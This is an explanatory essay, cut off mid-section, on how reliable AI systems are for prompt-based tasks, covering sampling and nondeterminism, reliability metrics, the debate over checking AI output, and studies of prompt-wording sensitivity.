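# Can current AI systems be trusted with prompt-based tasks, and how do users check their outputs?

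## What a prompt-based task is, and what it means for a system to be reliable

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The user writes a request in ordinary language, called a prompt, and may add documents to it. The model then generates a response one word or part of a word at a time. A prompt-based task is any work given to a model this way, such as drafting a letter, summarizing a document, writing code or answering a tax question. The same model does all of these, and nobody programmed it separately for each task, so no specification lists which requests it will get right. People have to find out by measuring its performance or checking its output.

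Many people now face that problem at work. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 45% of workers used AI for their job at least once a month. The 9% of workers who reported saving eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. In the euro area, 44% of employed people in a European Central Bank survey used AI at least weekly and about 18% used it daily, according to *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (Business Quarter, 2026). But most work is still done without it. In the US, workers used generative AI for 6.3% of all work hours in May, according to the tracker described in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026).

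### From the prompt to the answer

A user might paste a twelve-page supply contract into an AI system and ask for a summary and a list of every deadline. The software first splits the prompt and the contract into tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. The model then uses the whole sequence to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

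Suppose the contract requires 60 days' notice before renewal, and the answer so far reads "The notice period is". The model might give "60" a probability of 95%, "sixty" 3%, and "30" 1%. The usual procedure, called sampling, draws a token at random in proportion to these probabilities. The draw nearly always gives the right number, but one time in a hundred it gives "30", and the software then keeps that token and generates the rest of the answer from there. The basic procedure does not check the finished answer against the contract.

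Sampling is the main reason the same prompt can give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. Higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token. Even at temperature 0, the same prompt often gives different answers in practice, though in principle the answer should be the same every time.

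Horace He explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, for instance, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 changes nothing, but if the two 4s are added together first, 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A model does an enormous number of additions for each token. He showed that the calculation is repeatable for a given set of requests, although many engineers had blamed the leftover variation on parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. But a server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The number of other people using the service at that moment therefore shifts the last digits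 of the probabilities, and when two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can change which one is more probable.

He sent an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so the difference did no harm here, but it would matter more if some responses said "three deadlines" and others said "four deadlines".

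Engineers can remove this variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 of He's answers were identical, but in a separate test on a smaller model, it lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same fix in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, with an average slowdown of about 34%. SGLang also lets users fix the seed, the number that starts off the random draws, so that answers repeat even with sampling on. This helps anyone who needs to reproduce a result, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate.

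Current products add to this basic loop. Reasoning models work through the task at length in writing before they answer, which lets them recheck the contract and correct mistakes. Their providers generally don't let users set the temperature. Search tools fetch web pages or files and add them to the prompt, so the model may see different material when asked the same question on different days. An agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a file system or a program that runs code. It might read the contract, look up the date of the last renewal in another folder, and enter the deadlines in a calendar. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that mistakes can spread from one step to the next. If each of ten steps goes right 99% of the time, and nothing later repairs an error, the whole task goes right about 90% of the time.

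Trusting an agent means trusting the whole system, of which the model is only one part. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents it as current, a technician follows it, and the action is wrong although no single component has obviously failed. The hardware also matters a little. Engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, noticed informally that their agents' success rates varied with the time of day, probably because network traffic did. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured the variation using 60,000 agent runs, a run being one attempt by a system at one task. The same agent's score on the same set of tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used, and the variation persisted at temperature 0.

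### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of tasks that a system gets right. Most benchmarks report it, but it leaves out much of what a user needs to know. For example, two systems could each get 60% of contracts right, with one handling every short contract correctly and failing on every long one, and the other having a 60% chance of getting any given contract right. Users can work safely with the first system by giving it only short contracts, but they have no such rule for the second.

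Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system gets things right. Engineers traditionally define it more strictly, as the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan and colleagues want to hold AI systems to a version of that standard. They argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence, which no longer counts once someone changes the model or its tools. For the contract task, this would mean deciding whether a missed deadline and an invented one both count as failures, saying which kinds of contract are in scope, and testing again after each update.

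Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, doubt that the classical definition can yet apply to AI agents. People send agents an open-ended mix of requests, so there is no fixed set from which to compute a failure rate, and an agent can reach a correct result by a method nobody would have approved. Their Princeton study instead measures several kinds of behaviour separately, and it found reliability improving more slowly than accuracy. Four of its measures matter most to someone deciding whether to use an answer.

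**Consistency** is whether repeated runs of the same task end the same way. A customer-service agent is inconsistent if, given the same customer and policy, it approves a refund in three runs out of five and refuses it in the other two. For a task with success rate $p$, the study scores consistency as $(2p-1)^2$ and averages the scores over tasks. The refund case, with $p = 0.6$, scores 0.04. A task that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1, because the measure, by design, does not depend on whether the outcome is right. Consistency is not always desirable. Someone who asks twice for ten advertising slogans presumably wants different ones the second time.

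**Robustness to rewording** means that a system does equally well when a request is worded differently but keeps its meaning. "List the deadlines in this contract" and "Which dates do we have to act by?" should produce the same dates. Prompt sensitivity is the opposite, the extent to which rewording changes the answer. The Princeton measure divides accuracy on reworded prompts by accuracy on the originals, so a fall from 80% to 72% gives 0.9. This ratio can miss changes in individual answers. If rewording breaks ten answers and fixes ten others, accuracy stays the same and the score is 1, even though twenty users got a different result because of their phrasing. The study uses similar ratios for faults, such as a search tool timing out, and for format changes, such as dates written in a new style.

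**Calibration** is whether a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a system attaches "90% sure" to a hundred deadlines, about ninety of them should be correct. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a software team that automatically blocks any code change in which an agent reports a bug with more than 85% confidence. The team later finds that warnings made with 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time, and that the rule has blocked dozens of good changes. To measure calibration, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

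**Discrimination** is whether a system is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A well-calibrated system can still discriminate poorly. If it gets 70% of deadlines right and marks every one "70% sure", its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help a user find the wrong ones. The usual measure takes every pair of one right and one wrong answer and counts how often the right one has the higher confidence. Random confidence scores would get 50%. With good discrimination, a user can check only the eight dates in a list of forty that the system is least confident about, even when the percentages themselves are off, because only the ranking matters.

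The Brier score measures both qualities in a single number. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. (The Princeton study subtracts it from 1, so higher is better there.) The system that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time scores 0.21. A system with the same accuracy that gives its right answers 95% confidence and its wrong ones 30% scores about 0.03.

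None of these measures accounts for how bad a failure is, so a misnamed file and a deleted one both count as one error. The Princeton study scores severity separately because averaging would hide a rare disaster.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Consistency has consequences that a single percentage conceals, and some simple arithmetic brings them out. Suppose a system gets a task right with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. Researchers call this pass@k. The probability that all $k$ succeed is $p^k$, which they write as pass^k. For five runs the two come apart quickly:

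| Right on a single run | Right at least once in five | Right all five times |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 75% | 99.9% | 23.7% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59.0% |
| 99% | over 99.999% | 95.1% |

A system that is right 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but has only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five.

The at-least-once figure is nearly irrelevant to someone who runs a task once and relies on the result. It is useful to people who can make several attempts and tell which ones worked, as programmers sometimes can by running each candidate program against a set of tests. To recognise the correct list of deadlines among five, the person with the contract would have to read the contract, which is the work they wanted to avoid. Their chance of getting a correct list for this one contract is the single-run figure, 90%. If they use the system regularly,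 the every-time figure matters more, since the chance of getting five correct lists for five contracts is 59%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, also start from the user, who wants the task done without having to ask again, and treat single-run success as a central measure that needs to be supplemented with repeated runs. How much a one-in-ten error rate matters also depends on who sees the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable working on its own.

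Real tasks vary in difficulty, but the table assumes they are all equally hard. Suppose a system always gets nine contracts in ten right and always gets the tenth wrong. Its accuracy is still 90%. But if it runs five times on one contract picked at random, the chance that it is right every time is 90%, and so is the chance that it is right at least once, because every run on a given contract gives the same result. Milletarì and Kundu build their statistics around this distinction between chance within a task and differences among tasks, which an average mixes together. A person who handles five different contracts gains nothing from the extra consistency, because the chance that the system gets all five right is still 59%. They also lose a warning sign, since rerunning a contract the system gets wrong produces the same wrong list.

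Current systems fall between these two extremes. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran models eight times on each of a set of financial audit tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed a single run 69% of the time. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have passed all five of five runs about 16% of the time and at least one 99.7% of the time. In fact it passed all five 48% of the time and at least one 85% of the time. Over all eight runs, it passed 44% of the tasks every time and 13% never, and the result varied between runs on the other 43%.

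The same results show that systems with similar accuracy can differ widely in consistency. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 29% and 28% on a single run, but the share of tasks passed in all eight runs was 18% for Gemini and essentially zero for Kimi.

Longer tests widen the gap further. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 simulated office jobs, such as changing a hotel booking or processing a refund, and ran each job twenty times. They counted a run as a success only if the company's records ended up in the right state and nothing else had changed. Claude Opus 5 had the best single-run score, 66.5%, and completed 47.5% of the jobs on all twenty runs. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, scored 51.7% on a single run. It completed 89% of the jobs at least once in twenty runs but 11% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single-run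 accuracy but second on jobs completed every time.

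## Three answers to the question of trust

Everyone in this debate agrees that AI systems make errors, and the companies that sell them say so on screen. Claude's notice reads "Claude is AI and can make mistakes. Please double-check responses," and *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?* (Lefkowitz, 2026) quotes similar ones from ChatGPT and Gemini. People disagree about what users should do about the errors. Some think the best systems are now good enough for most everyday work, and are improving so fast that doubts soon go out of date. Others reply that users have to check the whole answer because any part of it could be wrong, and that this takes back most of the time AI saved. A third group finds both answers too general, because trust should depend on the task.

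### Good enough, and improving fast

Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, put the optimistic view to a very large audience in February 2026. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) compares the moment to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus and most others thought the worry overblown. His main evidence was his own job. Until a few months earlier, he would ask an AI system for a program and then go back and forth with it over corrections, but now, he wrote, "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job." SFist's *AI insiders are sounding alarms* (2026) reports that he tied the change to two models released on February 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

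In his essay, originally titled *Something Big Is Happening*, Shumer anticipated readers whose own experience with AI was worse. He argued that free AI products are more than a year behind the paid ones, so judging AI by them is like judging smartphones by a flip phone. He also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who predicts that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That prediction implies considerable trust in AI, since employers could hardly replace those workers with systems whose output they couldn't rely on.

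The argument is that people who use the best models heavily already hand over whole tasks and accept the results, and that the models are improving faster than almost anyone expected. Any bad experience or published error rate therefore describes a system that a better one has replaced or will soon replace. By this reasoning, a person who holds back because of last year's failures is probably too cautious now and will certainly be too cautious soon.

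The best evidence for the claim about speed comes from Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI. In October 2026, he scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A reader who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to eighteen months would have predicted progress well.

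| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming problems | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that a model completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

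The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given that a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He blames his low forecasts partly on doubt that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and partly on misreading the curve. Progress is steady on a scale where a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

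"Almost everyone" is a little strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey covering only 2025 and found that most of the median forecasts were close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath and the result was 40.7%, although their forecast for Cybench, a hacking test, was 20 percentage points too low. Some people also expected too much. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that actual progress was about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, *AI 2027*, and later raised the estimate to 75%. But that scenario was unusually aggressive, and three-quarters of its pace is still very fast. The claim that progress has exceeded ordinary expectations holds up well.

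Todd was writing about forecasts, though, and his numbers are weaker evidence that AI can be trusted. A computer can check FrontierMath answers automatically, and programming contests run every entry against tests. Even cautious people expect AI to do well under these conditions. The time-horizon figure measures task length, so a model with a three-hour horizon at 80% still fails one three-hour task in five. Revenue is better evidence of everyday usefulness, since customers keep paying, but they also pay for plenty of drafts that they then correct.

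The optimists concede quite a lot. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Ben Stolovitz, a research engineer at Salesforce who spends about $3,000 a month on AI, found that almost everything about how he used it changed within a year. Yet Stolovitz (2026), in *How I use AI (Oct 2026)*, also describes researchers who delegate their thinking to machines, and he is drafting a personal policy because he thinks people have no settled norms for using the tools. Chilson and Frazier (2026), replying to Shumer in *Something big is happening in AI*, accept that AI completes complex tasks faster than ever, but they call his tone and his other conclusions irresponsible.

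### An error could be anywhere

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, studies how people work with automated advice. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, written for The Conversation in November, Feigh (2026) argued that speed is the wrong thing to measure. Someone who delegates a report to AI gives up control over how the work gets done but keeps responsibility for the result. The engineer David Woods described this problem in 1985 in earlier kinds of automation. To regain control, the person has to check the report, and Feigh thinks that people underestimate what this involves.

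Her central point is that checkers don't know whether there is an error, where it might be, or what form it might take, so they have no obvious place to stop. Writers, by contrast, can generally tell when their own work is finished. AI output gives checkers little help, because it sounds equally confident whether it is good or bad.

Suppose an AI system extracts forty deadlines from a contract, and each has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is wrong is $1 - 0.98^{40}$, or about 55%. If a user checks the first twenty and finds no errors, the chance of an error among the other twenty is still 33%. If the first thirty are correct, the chance of an error among the last ten is 18%. If the user does find a mistake, there may still be another. These figures cover only the dates on the list. To find a deadline that the system left out, the user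 has to read the contract.

Feigh divides the burden of checking into mental effort, time and motivation. Checking takes mental effort because people are searching for errors that may not exist. She compares it to airport security, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones. It takes time partly because each error found starts a new round of correcting and rechecking, and research on AI suggestions has found that people are less likely to fix a mistake when fixing it takes more work. Motivation suffers because an hour of checking that turns up nothing feels wasted. All three problems are made worse because people remember what they wrote themselves much better than what they only read, and tend to believe text that reads easily.

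This lets Feigh reply to the optimists that a better system may get worse supervision, because people look less carefully for errors when errors are rarer. But fewer errors may still get through. If errors fall from ten in every hundred answers to one, while the share that reviewers miss triples from 20% to 60%, the number missed still falls from 2 per hundred answers to 0.6. Better models leave users worse off only if people almost completely stop checking, or if they start using the models for work where each mistake does more damage.

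Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, proposed in his paper on the "verification-value paradox" (2025) that any efficiency gain from AI in legal practice brings a matching increase in the need for manual checking, often leaving almost no net value. In his formula, as given in eDiscovery Today's *Verification-Value Paradox* (2026), net value equals efficiency gains minus verification costs. The Lawyer Mag's *Lawyers should weigh possible reputational cost of AI use* quotes his reason for expecting the two to rise together: the more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes harm their clients, and so the more important checking becomes.

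The formula is hard to dispute, but the proportionality is a guess, which Yuvaraj presents as a hypothesis in University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). A critic in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* objected that the paper has no new empirical evidence, and that a law firm can gain from AI in some parts of a case even if it is useless for legal research. The second objection seems right, because checking a summary of a file the lawyer already knows well is much less work than checking twenty unfamiliar citations, and nothing in the formula makes the work of checking one grow with the usefulness of the other. A writer at Above the Law accepts Yuvaraj's conclusion for lawyers but grants that AI does many things well where the risks of being wrong are small.

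Feigh's claim is more modest than Yuvaraj's. She accepts that economists have found gains from AI in office work, and that the studies don't establish a "tax" on every use. She asks employers to give people the time, training and authority to check, and to count the cost of the whole process. Within days, Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, cited her article and concluded that AI is more trouble than it's worth, which Feigh didn't say.

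### What 80,508 users said

Users' own accounts offer some evidence for both sides. In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, covers 80,508 participants in 159 countries. The interviewer asked what they hoped for from AI, whether it had ever taken a step towards that, and how its development might conflict with their values. Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

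Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7% of people, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). The category covered invented facts, fake citations and checking that defeats the purpose of using AI. One American complained of a permanent "fact-check tax" when an assistant is confident and often wrong. A researcher recalled getting "answers that were internally consistent, confident, and wrong in subtle but compounding ways."

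Anthropic also compared five pairs of benefits and harms across whole interviews. Decision-making was the only area in which more people mentioned the harm than the benefit. Unreliable answers got in the way of good decisions for 37% of respondents, while 22% said that AI helped them decide better. Of those who described the harm, 79% had experienced it themselves. Half of all respondents mentioned saving time, and about 18% mentioned gains that proved illusory, either because checking used them up or because more work arrived. Nearly half of lawyers had run into unreliability firsthand, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of real benefits for their decisions.

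Of the respondents, 81% said that AI had taken a step towards what they hoped for, but a single good experience would be enough for someone to say so. The sample also favours positive answers, because the respondents were active users who chose to take part and had already found Claude worth keeping. It left out anyone who had given up in frustration. The 26.7% counts people who raised unreliability as a worry in answer to an open question, so it is not an error rate. Still, it is striking that unreliability was the most common worry among people with this much reason to like the product. The interviews fit badly with both the claim that AI is worthless once people check it and the claim that the problem is out of date.

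### It depends on the task

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, starts from nearly the same premises as Feigh. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) answers Shumer by comparing AI with earlier office technology. A spreadsheet could pass on a bad number, but it did not invent arithmetic, and a search engine could return irrelevant pages, but it did not fabricate them. AI produces the finished writing or code, and can be wrong in ways that look plausible. When someone is accountable for the outcome, AI's output is therefore a draft, and the gain is the time saved in drafting minus the time spent making sure it is sound.

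Faster models may disappoint when most of the time goes to checking their output. Suppose a report takes five hours by hand, but only half an hour of prompting and two hours of checking with AI, a saving of two and a half hours. A model that drafted the report instantly would save only another half hour, whereas one whose drafts took half as long to check would save another hour. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend this reasoning, arguing that firms can expand the supply of machine work almost indefinitely by buying computing power, but human attention stays limited, so the share of work that people can verify shrinks. Using AI to check AI helps less than it appears to when both systems are prone to the same mistakes.

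Frey thinks the checking argument applies to fewer tasks than its sweeping version implies. He thinks the benefit of using AI depends on how serious an error would be and how easily someone can test the result. AI helped with customer support, where answers are standardised and easy to judge, but in one trial experienced programmers working on their own complicated projects got slower with it. The same person might reasonably accept an AI system's list of names for a company picnic without checking it, but refuse to send a tax return that nobody had read.

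*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) builds a similar distinction into a model of human effort. In the model, $E$ is the size of a job, $\nu$ is the share of it that is new to the system, and $v$ is how far a computer can check the result, from 0 to 1. The model also uses $\alpha$, the rate at which an agent corrects itself when it has tests to run, and $c_v$, the human effort needed to review each unit of work. The last column below gives an invented example of a 100-hour job with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $c_v = 0.1$, in which a fifth of the new kinds of work is really new.

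| Kind of job | Example | Human effort | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, easy to test | Fixing a common bug | Roughly constant | A few at most |
| New, easy to test | A new algorithm with a set of tests | $\nu(1-\alpha v)E$ | 10 |
| Routine, hard to test | A standard report | $c_v E$ | 10 |
| New, hard to test | Product strategy | $(\nu + c_v)E$ | 30 |

The first row is the only one where human effort stays flat as the job grows. Tests reduce the work of checking, but someone still has to decide what the new parts should do. The model is theoretical, and real jobs mix all four kinds, but it explains how a programmer who fixes bugs and a consultant who writes strategy can use the same system and form opposite opinions of it.

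A single chat can mix different kinds of answer. In *How to know if you can trust an artificial intelligence chatbot's answer* (2026), an article that the Kansas Press Association carried, the University of Virginia's dean of libraries classifies answers as factual, interpretive, constructive or strategic. A reader can often check a fact against a source. An interpretation may be accurate and still depend on a choice about which evidence matters, and well-reasoned advice may be wrong for the person who receives it. Chatbots write all four in the same fluent prose, so readers can easily treat them alike.

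Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between an assistant and an agent working alone. They accept lower reliability from the assistant because someone reviews its work. For unattended use where mistakes are serious, they want success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% before they would stop worrying about how predictable the failures are. Frey similarly points out that an agent that moves money or deletes a database does its damage before anyone has read its output, whereas a paragraph invented by a chatbot is annoying.

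The Princeton researchers disagree with the optimists about how soon AI systems will become reliable, though they admit they may be wrong. A straight line through their reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years. They expect slower progress, with the step from 90% to 99% about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. Todd's observation about curves concerns scores climbing from near zero, where each doubling is a large gain. Near the top, progress means cutting the remaining failures by a constant factor, so even rapid improvement adds fewer and fewer points. Both descriptions could be correct, in which case AI could be remarkably good at hard problems for some years before it is reliable enough to run a payroll unsupervised.

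If trust depends on how easily people can check outputs, making them easier to check can increase it. Fahn and Li, in an essay for the University of Hong Kong, note that polish used to be a rough sign of effort but no longer is. Because reviewing everything more carefully can't keep up with the volume, they point to software teams where people decide in advance what counts as correct and write it into specifications and tests. For the supply contract, this might mean requiring a clause number and an exact quotation for every deadline. A simple program could then confirm that each quotation appears in the document, though it would not detect omitted deadlines.

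Fahn and Li concede that this won't work for most office work. Software can verify a mathematical proof completely, but strategy, policy analysis and research summaries depend on judgement. For such work, they want employers to change the incentives and to promote people as readily for catching a subtle error as for producing a report. Otherwise workers will sensibly put their effort into output that managers can see. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, warn that expert reviewers may resign under the load, and that the junior staff who replace them may sign off AI work more readily. Frey also worries that if firms stop hiring juniors because AI writes the first drafts, they will eventually run short of people able to judge those drafts. He proposes audit trails, records of where claims came from, and professional standards for checking, but accepts that all of these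 will arrive much more slowly than new models.

### Where the disagreement turns on facts

Some of this difference comes from temperament or from whose work people have in mind, but much of it depends on things researchers can measure.

If small changes in the wording of a request change the answer, the success of a practised user like Shumer is a poor guide to what a beginner will get. The usefulness of Todd's evidence also depends on whether more capable models are more dependable, since a model can solve harder problems than its predecessor and still fail unpredictably on easy ones. The Princeton measurements suggest that dependability has lagged behind capability.

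Feigh's argument is strongest if AI systems invent facts often enough to matter and give no sign of where. If inventions are rare, or occur mostly in kinds of request that users can learn to recognise, people can check selectively and keep most of the time that AI saves them. Results from real workplaces are relevant to all of these arguments because they include the awkward documents and half-explained requests that benchmarks tend to leave out. They can also show whether Frey's distinction between easily tested work and other work predicts where AI has gone wrong.

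Knowing how much work checking takes would settle much of the argument between Yuvaraj and his critics, who disagree about whether that work grows in step with the gains. All three positions also depend on people's ability to catch errors, more than their proponents admit. The optimists' users are presumably catching the mistakes that matter, and the Princeton authors grant their discount because someone reviews the output. If reviewers miss most errors, that discount is too generous, and the hours that Feigh wants employers to pay for would improve accuracy less than she hopes.

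## How much the wording of a request changes the answer

Researchers had noticed by 2020 that small changes to a prompt could change a model's answers, and later studies measured how large the effect could be. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only a prompt's spacing, capital letters and separators, so that "Question:" might become "QUESTION -". Accuracy differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats that a person would treat as the same. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions. Across 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test items, paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, reviews this early work and adds the case of Llama 2 70B Chat, whose best prompt scored 45 points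 higher than its worst, which scored 9%.

Those models are several generations old. Newer tests give different estimates of how large the effect still is, partly because they change different things about the prompt and count different things as a change in the answer.

### Recent tests

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of rewording on 23 models, from the tiny Gemma 3 270M to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. One replaced words with synonyms. The other kept the words but rearranged the sentence, for instance by changing an active verb to a passive one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average and rearrangement by 1.64. The researchers conclude that models rely more on familiar words than on an understanding of grammar.

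Their own example suggests that 7.72 is too high. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the right answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version changes this to "Ladder of necessities", and changes one of the wrong answers from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". These are names of theories, so a psychology student who knew the originals might hesitate too. The model that did the rewriting was told to leave technical terms alone, but evidently it didn't always do so. On SQuAD, a reading test where the answer is a phrase in a supplied passage, the researchers told it not to change that phrase. The average loss there was 3.38 points with synonyms and 2.72 with rearranged sentences, so most of the difference between the two kinds of rewording disappeared.

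The researchers also ran a medical test, AMEGA, which has 20 diagnostic cases with 135 open questions written by physicians. An AI grader scores each answer against clinical guidelines, with up to 50 points per case. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the 23 models' scores by 1.25 points on average, and rearranging sentences lowered them by 0.54. With synonyms, GPT-5 mini fell from 39.6 to 37.5, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 0.1. These losses are small, and smaller than the differences between many of the models. But an average over 20 cases could hide one in which the reworded question led a model to leave out an urgent test, so the results don't establish whether rewording is safe in medicine.

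Rankings stayed almost the same on MMLU but changed on the other two tests. With synonyms, GPT-4.1 Nano dropped from 8th to 12th place on SQuAD. With rearranged sentences, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 14th to 9th. Someone choosing between models based on a difference of a point or two could easily have chosen differently if the testers had phrased their questions another way.

Nobody has found a dependable rule about which kinds of rewording are risky. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which had a model label texts for business research, ranked the effects of different kinds of rewording in the opposite order from Kostić. Restructuring the clauses of the instruction shifted the labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, and turning verbs into nouns shifted them by 16.5 points. Using synonyms shifted them by about 3 points, which could have been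 chance.

At the other extreme, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, detected no effect from rewording. Their benchmark describes small emergencies, such as rain falling on both a spaniel in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour, and asks models which to move first. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded all 285 prompts, and two other models checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and constraints, used natural English and really changed the wording. The researchers kept the 262 rewrites that passed every check. They ran the originals and the rewrites four times each on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash, Kimi K3 and Jev 1.13, and compared how often each model put the person or animal first. The changes ranged from a fall of 5.6 points to a rise of 2.1, and none was statistically reliable.

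The strict screening is the best feature of this test, since it removes rewrites like "Ladder of necessities". But the test measured which option a model chose, and neither option counted as correct. For Jev, the uncertainty range included both a fall of 22 points and a rise of 10. The researchers say the result doesn't extend to arbitrary rewording.

The largest of the recent studies asks which requests are most sensitive. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, took 12,000 instructions, such as coding jobs, creative writing and calculations, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each. One model, Qwen-plus, answered all 132,000 prompts, and another, Grok 4 Fast, scored the answers from 1 to 100. For each group of eleven prompts, the researchers then computed the average score and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around that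 average. Groups with higher averages had less spread, and a straight line fitted the relationship fairly well:

$$\text{average score} = 93.6 - 1.083 \times \text{standard deviation}$$

On this line, a request averages about 88 when its variants' scores have a standard deviation of 5, and about 72 when the standard deviation is 20. The paper calls this a scaling law and interprets it as a sign that good prompts are also stable.

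Part of the link between higher average scores and smaller spread is arithmetic, though. If ten variants score 90 and one scores 20, that one failure lowers the average to 84 and raises the standard deviation to 20. Scores that average near 100 can hardly vary. The choice of variants also widens the spread. Only two in ten are ordinary paraphrases, and the rest add irrelevant background, change the style drastically, make the request vaguer or fill it with typing errors. The grading widens it further, because the grader saw all eleven answers together, judged them against the original instruction, and was told to give different scores even for subtle differences in quality. It is plausible that easy, well-specified requests survive rewording better, but the exact slope is not very reliable.

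These tests suggest that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning lowers a recent model's average accuracy by a few points at most, and often has no detectable effect. Drops of 76 points occurred in older models and were partly due to how researchers scored those models.

### Why two wordings can lead to different answers

Language models are trained on a great deal of human language, yet they can treat two wordings of the same request differently. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an explanation that starts from how a model represents a prompt internally. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates them. After the last layer, the final token's list determines the probability of every possible next token.

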